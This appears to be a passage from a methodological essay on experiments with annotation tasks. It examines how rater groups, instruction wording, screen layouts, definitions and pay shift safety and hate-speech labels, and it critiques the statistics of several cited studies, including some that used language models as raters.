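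Last, the researchers fit a simple formula to each rater's labels, in which a text is safe unless some concept counts against it. In one version, each concept has a weight of zero or more, and a text is unsafe if the weights of its concepts reach a threshold. The other version is a list of rules, such as "a false claim and a chatbot that changes the subject", and a text is unsafe if it matches any of them. Comparing two raters' formulas shows which concepts or rules only one of them uses.

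Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as judges. On new texts, the version with weights predicted the judges' labels with 73% to 82% accuracy in one dataset and 74% to 79% in another, whereas their abstract reports over 80%. The version with rules caught 47% to 78% of the texts that a judge had called unsafe.

In a second test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The fitted formulas recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a prediction, and asked the judges to label the new versions. The judges' labels matched the formulas' predictions for most of them. The rewriting test is better evidence than accuracy that the concepts affect a judge's decisions, because it changes the text and observes the label. But some rewrites only added a disclaimer, and human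 raters did not see edited texts in any of these tests.

For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts that describe what the user and the chatbot do. They fitted a formula to each of the 123 raters' labels and compared it with one fitted to the experts' labels. The 123 apparently include the 19 raters whom the dataset's builders dropped for low-quality work. Besides raters who judged the user's words, they found some who called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting, and others who did so when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

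They also fitted formulas to the majority label in each demographic group. The Millennials' formula had a rule against a kind chatbot that changes the subject after a false claim, while the formula for Gen X and older raters did not. The rule applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot then asked about Mount Everest. A rule specific to college-educated raters flagged a reply that suggested tea for a cough.

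These are single conversations, and using majorities exaggerates differences, since groups in which 51% and 49% say "unsafe" get opposite labels. With 350 conversations and many possible combinations of concepts, random groups of raters would probably also have some rules specific to each group. Shuffling the raters between groups would show how many such rules to expect by chance.

Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences, and they acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why. They treat raters who judge the user's words as having misunderstood the task. But a rater who understood the task and thinks any friendly reply to a racist user is unsafe could produce the same labels, and so the same rule. The labels alone can't distinguish this judgement from a misunderstanding. A requester could tell a random half of the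 raters more clearly to ignore the user's side and see whether the rule disappears. However, some raters might drop it only because the requester had overruled them.

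## Experiments that vary definitions, instructions and screen layout

A requester who suspects that raters have misread a task can reword it for a random half of them and compare the two halves' labels. The same design can test a new definition, a different screen layout or a note about who wrote the post. It measures the change's effect on one pool's labels. To learn whether the change also narrows the gap between two groups, the requester has to run the experiment in both.

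### What random assignment identifies

Suppose each rater in pool P is randomly assigned version 1 or version 2 of the instructions and then labels a set of conversations. The two groups are random samples of the same pool, so their average labels estimate M(P, 1) and M(P, 2). The difference between these averages estimates E(P), the effect on that pool of replacing version 1 with version 2.

The estimated effect of wording applies only to people in the rater pool, since people who refuse labelling work might respond differently. Random assignment to a version has to come after raters accept the task, because seeing a version's pay or content in advance can change who accepts. If raters quit one version because it is boring, those who finish it are no longer a random sample of those who accepted.

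When raters aren't randomly assigned to versions of a task, differences between the versions' labels can easily come from differences between the raters. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for raters to show how two neighbouring sentences relate. Raters either inserted a linking phrase, such as "consequently", or wrote a question that linked the sentences. Both versions covered the same 1,200 sentence pairs, but each had its own entry test and so its own pool of raters, with 199 people for the linking phrases and 43 for the questions. The difference between the two sets of labels is M(Q, 2) − M(P, 1), which mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the pool, as in the earlier example of the developer who changed both in the same year.

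### Why the rater is the unit

As in studies of group gaps, repeated labels from one rater are not independent. An experiment that assigns people to versions of the task therefore has only as many independent units as people, however many items each person labels.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares harm ratings from 60 raters whose version of the task drew on their lived experience with ratings from 44 who used a control version. Each rater labeled ten items. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second. The paper reports p = 0.029 for this difference when the unit of analysis is the rater, and p < 0.0001 when it is each of the 1,040 individual ratings. The second p-value makes a suggestive result look nearly certain. Averaging each rater's labels before comparing the versions avoids this problem, as does including a random intercept for each rater.

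### One version per rater or several

Showing each rater both versions is much more efficient, because a rater's general strictness cancels out. In an invented example, 200 raters give 50 labels each. Their personal shares of "unsafe" labels have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and individual labels vary around the rater's share with a standard deviation of 40 points. If each rater sees one version, the standard error of the effect is about 2.3 points. If each rater labels 25 items under each version, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, assuming everyone responds equally to the change.

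The danger is carry-over, in which the first version affects the labels a rater gives under the second. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raters new to the task call 30% of items unsafe under a narrow definition and 50% under a broad one. Those who start with the narrow definition call only 44% unsafe when they switch to the broad one, and those who start with the broad definition call 36% unsafe when they switch to the narrow one. If half the raters take each order, the averages are 33% for the narrow definition and 47% for the broad one, so the measured effect is 14 points instead of 20.

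Balancing the order removes any effect that shifts labels in the second half of the session equally for everyone, such as fatigue. It fails here because the two orders shift the labels in opposite directions. The researcher can still recover the 20 points by using only the first version each rater saw, but this loses the precision gained from showing each rater both versions.

*The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a paper on experimental economics, argues that researchers should consider testing every condition on the same people as well as assigning different people to each, instead of always doing the latter. If the same raters use several definitions, there is a high risk that earlier definitions will affect later ratings, since raters are unlikely to forget a definition they have applied. This risk may be lower for screen layouts.

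The items a rater has already seen can also affect later ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Eckman, Beck and colleagues report in their 2022 slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, that raters called a set of middling tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. An experiment on instructions therefore needs to shuffle the items under every version of the instructions, or a difference in item order could look like an effect of the wording.

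### Question order

Those figures come from an experiment with 1,007 raters and 20 tweets, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) published as *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*. They also varied the order of the questions. In one version, raters chose whichever of "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" fitted best. The other versions asked about the two categories in turn. The percentages below come from a later paper by the same team, except for the last column, which is what remains after subtracting the other two:

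| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with three options | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first, then offensive language if the answer is no | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first, then hate speech if the answer is yes | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Asking about hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels by 7.3 points compared with asking about it second. But the versions differed in more than order, because the second question appeared only after certain answers. A rater in a hurry could skip it by answering "yes" to hate speech in one version and "no" to offensive language in the other. Both shortcuts would produce a difference in the observed direction, and survey researchers have found that people give such answers to shorten a questionnaire. Order alone could also explain the result, and this design cannot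 separate the two explanations.

### Five layouts for the same tweets

In the later paper, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues removed that shortcut by having raters consider both categories for every tweet, whatever they answered first. They recruited 917 US raters on Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All the raters read the same tutorial and definitions, and each labelled up to 50 of the same 3,000 tweets. Every tweet received three labels per category under each layout. The raters' demographics were similar across the layouts.

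| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

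The screen layout changed the hate speech rate by up to 6.7 points and the offensive language rate by up to 7.4. With two screens per tweet, the order of the questions changed the hate speech rate by 1.4 points, far less than in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments also used different tweets.

Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference and state that their tests allow for clustering within raters. That figure looks too high, because treating all the labels as independent gives a t of about 2.1, and allowing for clustering should reduce it. In Eckman and colleagues' slides, raters account for 3% of the variation in labels. With about 49 labels per rater, that would give a design effect of about 2.4 and a t of about 1.3. Comparing labels for the same tweets adds some precision, but not nearly enough to raise t to 5.93. The 1.4-point difference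 could therefore be due to chance.

The evidence for the two differences between the most extreme layouts is much stronger. Under the same assumption, both are about six standard errors from zero. They would still be about three standard errors from zero with a within-rater correlation of 0.2, the value assumed earlier for other datasets.

It is less clear why the layouts produced different results. The single screen produced the fewest labels in both categories, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made them draw too fine a distinction between them. The hate speech button always came first, and they regret not adding a sixth layout with the button order reversed.

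When raters went through all their tweets twice, they applied each category's label more often if it came in the first pass. Boredom in the second pass could explain this, but nobody tested it. Random assignment shows that the layout changed the labels, but not how.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. But each majority label came from three people, and two different groups of three would often disagree even under the same layout. The experiment did not repeat any layout to measure how often this happens, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement the layouts caused.

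### From layouts to trained models

Kern and colleagues tested whether the differences affect an automated classifier by training BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%.

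On test labels from all five layouts combined, accuracy for offensive language ranged from 77.2% for the classifier trained on single-screen labels to 80.2% for the one trained on labels from two screens with offensive language first. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1%, with training labels from that same two-screen layout, to 70.4%. The classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets, with alphas from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech.

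Kern and colleagues found that classifiers had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, for either hate speech or offensive language. An advantage would be expected if classifiers learned a distinct notion of hate speech from each layout. For offensive language, single-screen labels were hard to predict for classifiers trained on any layout.

Each classifier also learned from the labels of a different group of about 183 people. Kern and colleagues trained each classifier ten times with the same raters, changing only the random starting point. Nobody knows how much two classifiers would differ if two groups of raters used the same layout, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from which raters were assigned to each version. Kern and colleagues recommend collecting labels with several layouts, which would at least prevent a single layout from affecting the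 whole dataset.

### Telling raters about the author

A requester can also vary what raters know about a post's author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* because raters tended to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three versions of a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A control group of 110 raters saw only the tweet. Another 143 saw the tweet and its dialect, as classified by software, and 81 saw the tweet and its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect.

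These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| Version | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| With dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| With likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both cues made raters less likely to think someone could take offence, but only the racial cue clearly reduced the offence raters themselves reported.

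The versions differed in more than what raters knew about the author. The longer instructions also included advice that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and the version with race included worked examples that marked such tweets as harmless. Raters who simply followed this advice would produce the same result as raters who had changed their minds. To separate the effect of knowing the author's race from the effect of the advice, a researcher could give one group the race without comment and another group the advice without the race.

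The comparison between groups is also somewhat uncertain, because Sap and colleagues used different workers for each version but do not report assigning them at random. The instructions let people label as many tweets as they liked, so a few workers may have supplied much of the data for a version. About three quarters of the raters were White, so the estimated effects mostly describe how White raters respond to the cues.

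### Changing what the definition covers

Kern and colleagues kept their definitions fixed and varied the screen. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, a preregistered experiment on bias in the news. Like "safety", "bias" is a word people use for several things. The experiment used three definitions for each of four kinds of bias, based on different concepts in the research literature. For "linguistic bias", one definition covered loaded words, one covered grammar that hides who did something ("benefits were cut"), and one covered demeaning labels for people. Each definition had a short form with one example and a long form with more explanation and three examples.

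The 354 US raters each read six of 300 articles and rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that an article contained each kind of bias. Each rater received randomly assigned definitions and kept them for all six articles.

The concept used in the definition mattered most for linguistic bias, where the largest difference between definitions was 0.84 points, although the averages in the paper's text (3.77 for loaded words and 2.97 for demeaning labels) differ by 0.80. The largest differences for gender, context and political bias were 0.34, 0.21 and 0.19. The length of the definition had no detectable effect except on linguistic bias, where long definitions raised the average rating from 3.24 to 3.50.

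These tests treat the six ratings from one person as independent. The main model has a random intercept for each article but none for each rater. Wessel and colleagues argue that rater intercepts would be largely indistinguishable from the effect of the definition, because each rater saw only one definition per kind of bias. But well over 100 people were given each definition, and the differences among them show how much raters vary when the definition is the same. Rater intercepts are most necessary when, as here, each rater sees only one definition per kind of bias.

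If the correlation between one rater's six ratings were 0.2, the design effect would be 2, and each chi-squared statistic for the effect of the concept would be about half as large:

| Kind of bias | Reported chi-squared | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 110.0 | 55.0 |
| Gender | 27.8 | 13.9 |
| Political | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Context | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The threshold for significance is 5.99. The effects on linguistic and gender bias would easily remain significant after the correction, while the other two would narrowly miss significance.

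### Definitions against politics

Wessel and colleagues also conclude that the definition matters more than the rater's political orientation, whose effect they place within 0.10 scale points of zero. They do not say how large a change in orientation this limit covers. Orientation ran from 0 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), with a standard deviation of 2.28. If the limit applies to one step on the orientation scale, raters at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.70 points, which is close to the largest effect of any definition and more than three times the largest effect for political bias. If it applies to one standard deviation, they could differ by up to about 0.31 points.

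The missing rater intercepts also affect this comparison by making the standard errors too small, so it is too easy to conclude that an effect lies within the limit.

Opposing effects could also cancel out when averaged, as in the earlier example of raters who react more strongly to insults against their own group. The articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets, and conservatives may see bias in articles from left-wing outlets while liberals see it in those from right-wing outlets.

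The size of a definition's effect depends on which definitions the researcher compares. Wessel and colleagues deliberately made their definitions as different as they could defend. Two more similar definitions would probably have produced smaller effects, making the raters' politics seem more important. The experiment gives good evidence that changing the concept can shift ratings by most of a scale point, but it does not show that task framing generally matters more than values.

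### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Adding explanation to the definition had little effect on average ratings in Wessel and colleagues' study, but this does not show that detailed instructions are useless. The longer versions of the definition left out difficult cases to keep its meaning the same. Detailed guidelines do cover such cases, and they can affect how much raters disagree even if they barely change the average.

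*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes of labelling. In a descriptive task, raters give their own views, and their disagreement is treated as information about what people believe. In a prescriptive task, raters apply a rule that the requester has written, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. A researcher surveying opinions about hate speech needs a descriptive task, while a company enforcing its content policy needs a prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues argue that many datasets fit neither type because the requester never chose between them.

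To show the difference between descriptive and prescriptive labelling, one experiment randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

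| Group | Pairs of raters who agree | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | About 20% |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | About 17% |
| Rule with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | About 20% |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects for chance agreement. The detailed guidelines raised agreement, whereas asking about "criteria" was not enough on its own. Raters in the control group, who had only a short definition, agreed as little as those who gave their own opinion, and they disagreed about much the same tweets.

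The last column is calculated from the other two. Kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. For the descriptive group, 0.20 = (0.739 − C) / (1 − C), so C is about 0.674. If a share p of labels is "hateful", chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which gives p ≈ 0.20 if "hateful" is the rarer label. By this calculation, the guidelines removed most of the disagreement but changed the share of hateful labels by only about three points, so comparing only the averages would miss nearly all of the guidelines' effect.

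Raters who largely agree when following a rule may still hold different values. Disagreement in a descriptive task may reflect either different beliefs or error, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot easily separate the two. Guidelines leave some room for personal judgement, because no set of rules covers every post.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that raters label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule based on those facts. Training a model on the factual labels to judge rule-breaking therefore introduced notable error. If a safety policy bans insults, for example, asking raters whether a reply contains an insult and working out the violations afterwards may not produce the same labels as asking whether the reply breaks the policy.

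### Layout effects without people

Researchers can use language models to study task framing without a pool of human raters. Nothing carries over between separate queries, and a model cannot quit, get bored or hurry to finish.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven models the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment. They asked about hate speech and offensive language separately or together, with either category first. They presented the tweets one at a time or in batches of six, with or without asking the model how confident it was. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the twelve resulting versions.

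Repeating a version gives the baseline that the human experiment lacked. When the same model labelled the same tweets again under the same version, the median kappa was 0.91, compared with 0.76 between versions. Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

To compare the models with people, Reiter and colleagues used the six versions that did not ask about confidence, because the human raters never had that question. The standard deviation between versions was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech for the models, against 3.3 and 2.7 for people. The models' labels varied more, but the models and people did not have the same set of versions. Batching, which had no equivalent in the human experiment, lowered the models' rate for offensive language by 5.9 points on average.

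The models also responded differently from people to the same kind of change. Putting both categories on one screen lowered the human rate for offensive language by about 6 points. Asking the models about both together raised their rate by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first, the order closer to that on the human screen. For hate speech, asking about both together raised the rate for three models and lowered it for the other four.

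Wessel and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to definitions. They gave all 24 of their definitions to four models. For linguistic bias, the largest difference between concepts ranged from 1.08 to 1.47 points across the models, compared with 0.84 for people. For gender bias, one model's ratings barely changed with the definition because it gave nearly every article the lowest rating.

These results show that task framing can change labels even when the rater stays the same and neither fatigue nor a wish to finish sooner plays a part. They do not rule out those causes in people, who may respond to a layout for different reasons. A requester who tests a new layout on a language model therefore also has to test it on the raters who will use it.

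## Experiments that cross rater groups with task versions

To test whether a new version of the task changes the gap between two groups, a requester can use a factorial design, in which raters from every group work on every version.

The lynching conversation can serve as an example. Some DICES raters judged the user's words as well as the chatbot's reply, and the gap between Black and White raters could arise if Black raters did this more often. To find out, a researcher could recruit a fixed number of raters from each group. Within each group, a coin toss would decide who gets the original instructions and who gets a version with an extra sentence telling them to judge only the reply. In this table, the first column of figures comes from DICES and the rest are invented:

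| Share choosing "unsafe" | Original instructions | With the extra sentence | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| White raters | 36% | 34% | −2 |
| Gap | 34 points | 16 points | −18 |

The extra sentence reduces the gap between the rater groups from 34 points to 16, so the interaction, a difference of differences, is 16 − 34 = −18 points. If misreading explained the whole gap and the extra sentence corrected it, the gap would fall to zero. It would stay at 34 points if all the raters had understood the task but disagreed about the reply. Here, about half of the gap depends on the wording.

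### What the coin toss leaves open

The experiment randomly assigns the task's wording but not the raters' race. It therefore shows that the gap between racial groups depends on the wording, but it doesn't show that race caused the groups to respond differently. The difference could come from any one of the elements grouped under race, or from something correlated with them.

*On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) gives the example of a blood pressure drug that works better for people with a certain gene. If the gene is more common among people with one hair colour, the drug's effect will differ by hair colour, although dyeing someone's hair would not change how well the drug works. VanderWeele calls this effect modification and uses "interaction" only when the researcher considers intervening on both factors. In those terms, the −18 points are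 effect modification. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* makes the same distinction with the example of attending religious services, which may have different effects on people born in Australia and people born in Egypt even though no one is considering changing their birthplace.

An unchanged gap can also mislead. Suppose knowing the history of lynching makes raters respond less to the extra sentence, and labelling experience makes them respond more. If one group has more of both, the two effects could cancel out, and the sentence would seem to affect both groups equally.

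A researcher might want to claim that something about the raters, such as their historical knowledge, changes how they respond to the wording. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) shows that the study must then have measured every important common cause of the knowledge and the labels, such as age. The researcher splits the raters by version and, within each version, estimates how labels differ between raters with and without the knowledge, adjusting for those causes. The difference between the two estimates is the interaction. Simply comparing the wording's effect on knowledgeable raters with its effect on the others is not enough, because the two groups may also differ in age. The method also fails if the version affects the knowledge or the other measured characteristics, so it is safest to measure them before assigning versions.

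### How many raters an interaction needs

Suppose N raters divide equally among the four combinations of group and version, and their average labels have a standard deviation of σ within each combination. The average effect of the version compares one half of the raters with the other half, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the raters:

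√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of raters, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many raters. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times as many.

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such a study does find a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

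An interaction half the size of the average effect is realistic in some cases but not others, as examples in Gelman's 2023 follow-up with the same title show. If the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, so detecting the interaction takes sixteen times as many raters. If the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the average effect, and detecting either takes the same number of raters.

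The invented experiment on the lynching conversation has a large interaction, 18 points compared with an average effect of 11. But a single yes-or-no label is so noisy that the experiment would need about 220 raters per combination, or nearly 900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. DICES had 48 Black and White raters. Having each rater label more conversations would make their average less noisy, but it would not remove the differences between raters.

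In the earlier example of pools P and Q, the new instructions had an average effect of 11.5 points and the interaction was one point. If raters varied as much as in the example where 200 raters gave a standard error of 2.3 points, detecting the average effect would take about 60 raters, and detecting the interaction would take about 32,000.

Some researchers first show an effect in one group and then test whether it disappears in another. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that if the first experiment had 100 participants, a second that covers both groups needs 400 for the same statistical power if the effect disappears completely in the new group, and 800 if it falls by 70%.

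The new wording can have a significant effect on one group but not on the other even when the two effects are nearly equal, because their p-values can fall on either side of the threshold. Comparing p-values therefore doesn't show whether the groups respond differently. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, advises researchers to test whether the effects differ from each other (a test of interaction) and to report the difference with a confidence interval. It cites a survey in which only 42% of the 35 trial reports that analysed subgroups used such a test.

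Unequal group sizes make the interaction between rater group and task version harder to estimate precisely. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives the interaction's variance as 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N), where p is one group's share of the sample. If one group makes up 10% of the raters, the study needs 2.8 times as many raters as it would with equal groups. Fixed quotas for each group prevent accidental imbalance but may make the whole sample less representative of the population.

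### Four definitions of an argument

Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran a large experiment with this design in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*. Argument mining means finding the sentences in a text that make or support a claim, so the labels were not about safety. The raters were liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men from the United States, recruited on Prolific. Within each group, survey software randomly gave each rater one of four guidelines and about ten of 600 sentences on cloning or the minimum wage. The experiment had 1,013 raters, with 61 to 66 in each of the 16 combinations of group and guideline. The raters in each combination together labelled every sentence once.

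| Guideline | What raters had to find | Gap by politics | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opinionated claim, whatever its stance on the topic | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2 | A statement that clearly supports or contests something about the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 3 | Evidence or reasoning for or against something about the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | Evidence that clearly supports or contests something about the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 |

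Under guidelines 2 to 4, men and conservatives marked more sentences as claims or arguments than women and liberals did, and the difference was most pronounced among conservative men. The paper shows the size of the gaps only in a bar chart whose scale runs to 15 percentage points.

For guidelines 1 and 4, which had yes-or-no labels, the p-values put rough bounds on the gaps by politics and by gender. Each guideline received 2,400 labels, about 1,200 from each side of a comparison, so a gap of about 4 percentage points would be significant. The p-values imply that both gaps were under about 4 points for guideline 1 and at least 6.6 points for guideline 4. Guidelines 2 and 3 also asked which side a sentence supported, so their tests may partly reflect disagreement about that.

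Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the guideline, but they tested the gap under each guideline separately and did not report a test of whether it changed between guidelines. Based on the limits alone, the gap could have grown by as little as 2.6 points between guidelines 1 and 4, with a standard error of about 2.9. The tests also treat each rater's ten or so labels as independent. If labels from the same rater had a correlation of 0.2, a p-value of 0.01 under guideline 2 would rise to about 0.18, and one of 0.001 under guideline 4 would rise to about 0.045. A model with rater intercepts, fitted to the published labels, could directly test whether the gap changes with the guideline.

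The paper attributes the differences to the social characteristics of the groups rather than to the complexity of the guidelines. The experiment cannot establish this, because raters' politics and gender were not randomly assigned. The guidelines also differ in more than complexity. All except guideline 1 required raters to consider a sentence's stance on the topic, which may have led raters to draw on their politics when labeling. An experiment that added or removed only that requirement could test this.

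Their pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk shows why recruitment by group matters. They could not balance the groups there, and one liberal woman supplied all 600 labels under guideline 4. She marked 67% of the sentences as arguments, but one rater is too few to estimate the rate for liberal women.

### A conversation before labelling

For safety labels, the closest example is *Activating the Annotator*, from October 2026, which tests whether a task can bring raters' own experience to mind. Before labelling, raters go through a procedure called AXLE. They read about a local dispute, such as a boycott of a bakery that celebrated a minority's religious holiday, and then answer a language model's questions about their own connection to the subject, usually over five turns. The model turns their answers into a first-person narrative, which they can reread while labelling. Raters in the control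 version label without the story, conversation or narrative.

The 104 raters each judged ten of 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers had the posts written to be ambiguous, for example "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Half of the raters had lived experience of the topic according to their Prolific profiles, for instance as migrants or members of a minority religion. These are the average harm ratings:

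| | Control | Conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lived experience | 2.88 | 3.16 | +0.28 |
| Without lived experience | 2.68 | 3.08 | +0.40 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The gap between the two groups was 0.20 points without the conversation and 0.08 with it, an interaction of −0.12. When each rater's ratings were averaged, the conversation raised harm ratings (p = 0.029), but the two groups did not differ detectably (p = 0.61). The paper concludes that a rater's social position behaves like a state that the task can activate rather than a fixed attribute. It also concludes that the conversation had a larger effect on raters without lived experience.

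The study is too small to support either conclusion. The p-value of 0.029 for an effect of 0.34 points implies a standard error of roughly 0.16. With 30 raters per group in the conversation version and 22 in the control version, the interaction's standard error is about 0.31. Its 95% interval runs from −0.73 to 0.49, so the conversation may have narrowed the gap, widened it or left it unchanged. By the same calculation, the average difference between the groups is 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.43, so lived experience could matter as much as the conversation did.

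The paper backs the claim of a larger effect with separate p-values for raters without lived experience (0.0008) and with it (0.022). But those tests treat every label as independent. If the unit of analysis were the rater, neither effect would be significant on its own.

The cause of the average effect is also unclear. The paper does not report assigning raters to the two versions at random, and only the conversation version's introduction mentioned lived experience. If people read the introduction before accepting, it may have attracted different raters. The versions also differed in the story, the conversation, the narrative on the screen and the time before labelling. A story about hostility towards a minority might make anyone more alert to harm, even without a conversation about their own life. Giving one additional group the story alone, and another an equally long conversation about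 something unrelated, would help separate the effects of these differences.

After spending several minutes discussing how their background shapes what they read, raters may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The paper acknowledges that this could explain the higher ratings. Its main evidence against this explanation is that ratings also became more varied, which would be surprising if everyone were moving towards one expected answer. However, ratings would also become more varied if only some raters complied. For the immigration posts, which were assigned to more than half of the raters, agreement was slightly higher after the conversation (an alpha of 0.096 against 0.082).

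The researchers started with those immigration posts, using them as a pilot to settle the rules for the conversation and the narrative before moving on to religion and gender. The 56 raters who judged the posts therefore helped to shape the procedure that the study evaluates. The other two topics had only six raters per combination of group and version. A new study with the final procedure, random assignment and a much larger sample would be a better test.

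### When a task makes identity salient

*Activating the Annotator* gives some evidence that a task can make an identity salient, meaning that raters have it in mind while judging. Both versions of the task asked raters to explain each label in writing and to mention any influence of their identity or experience. In a subsample of 24 raters, 51% of the explanations after a conversation drew on personal experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% in the control version (p = 0.041 with raters as the unit of analysis).

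Some of this was probably compliance, since two of the twelve raters in the subsample who had the conversation ended all ten explanations with the same sentence. But others drew on experiences that the recruitment criteria did not cover. For posts about gender, some heterosexual men referred to their class or the region where they grew up. The group "without lived experience" therefore lacked only one kind of experience, and a conversation could bring other kinds to mind.

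A salient identity does not necessarily make raters stricter. Some raters said they judged a post harmless because they were unfamiliar with that kind of rhetoric. For posts tagged as being only about gender, the average harm rating was almost the same with the conversation (2.88) as without it (2.94), but the ratings were more spread out. This could mean raters moved in opposite directions, though only 12 people rated these posts in each version.

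In other tasks, raters describe their identity as they label. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), raters highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, attached aspects of their own identity to them, and explained how each aspect had influenced their judgement. This records reasons that a demographic form would miss. But the instructions presuppose that identity influenced the judgement, and the study was qualitative, with 30 participants, so it cannot show how the labels would have differed without the identity questions.

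Even ordinary demographic questions might make raters more aware of their identity. Jakobsen and colleagues asked about raters' backgrounds before showing them the guideline, whereas the DICES and POPQUORN raters answered such questions after labelling. If the early questions made raters think of themselves as conservatives or liberals, this could have widened the political gap under all four guidelines. To check, a researcher could recruit groups from existing platform profiles and randomly assign half of each group to answer the questions first and the other half to answer them last. The difference in the political gap between the two orders would be the interaction between group and question order, and detecting it would take as many raters as any other interaction of that size.

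## Pay: who accepts the work and how they do it

Raters usually want to know the pay before they accept a task, so it is more difficult to withhold until afterwards than new instructions are. A higher rate can therefore change labels both by bringing in people who would refuse the lower rate and by changing how the same people work, for example by giving them a reason to read more slowly.

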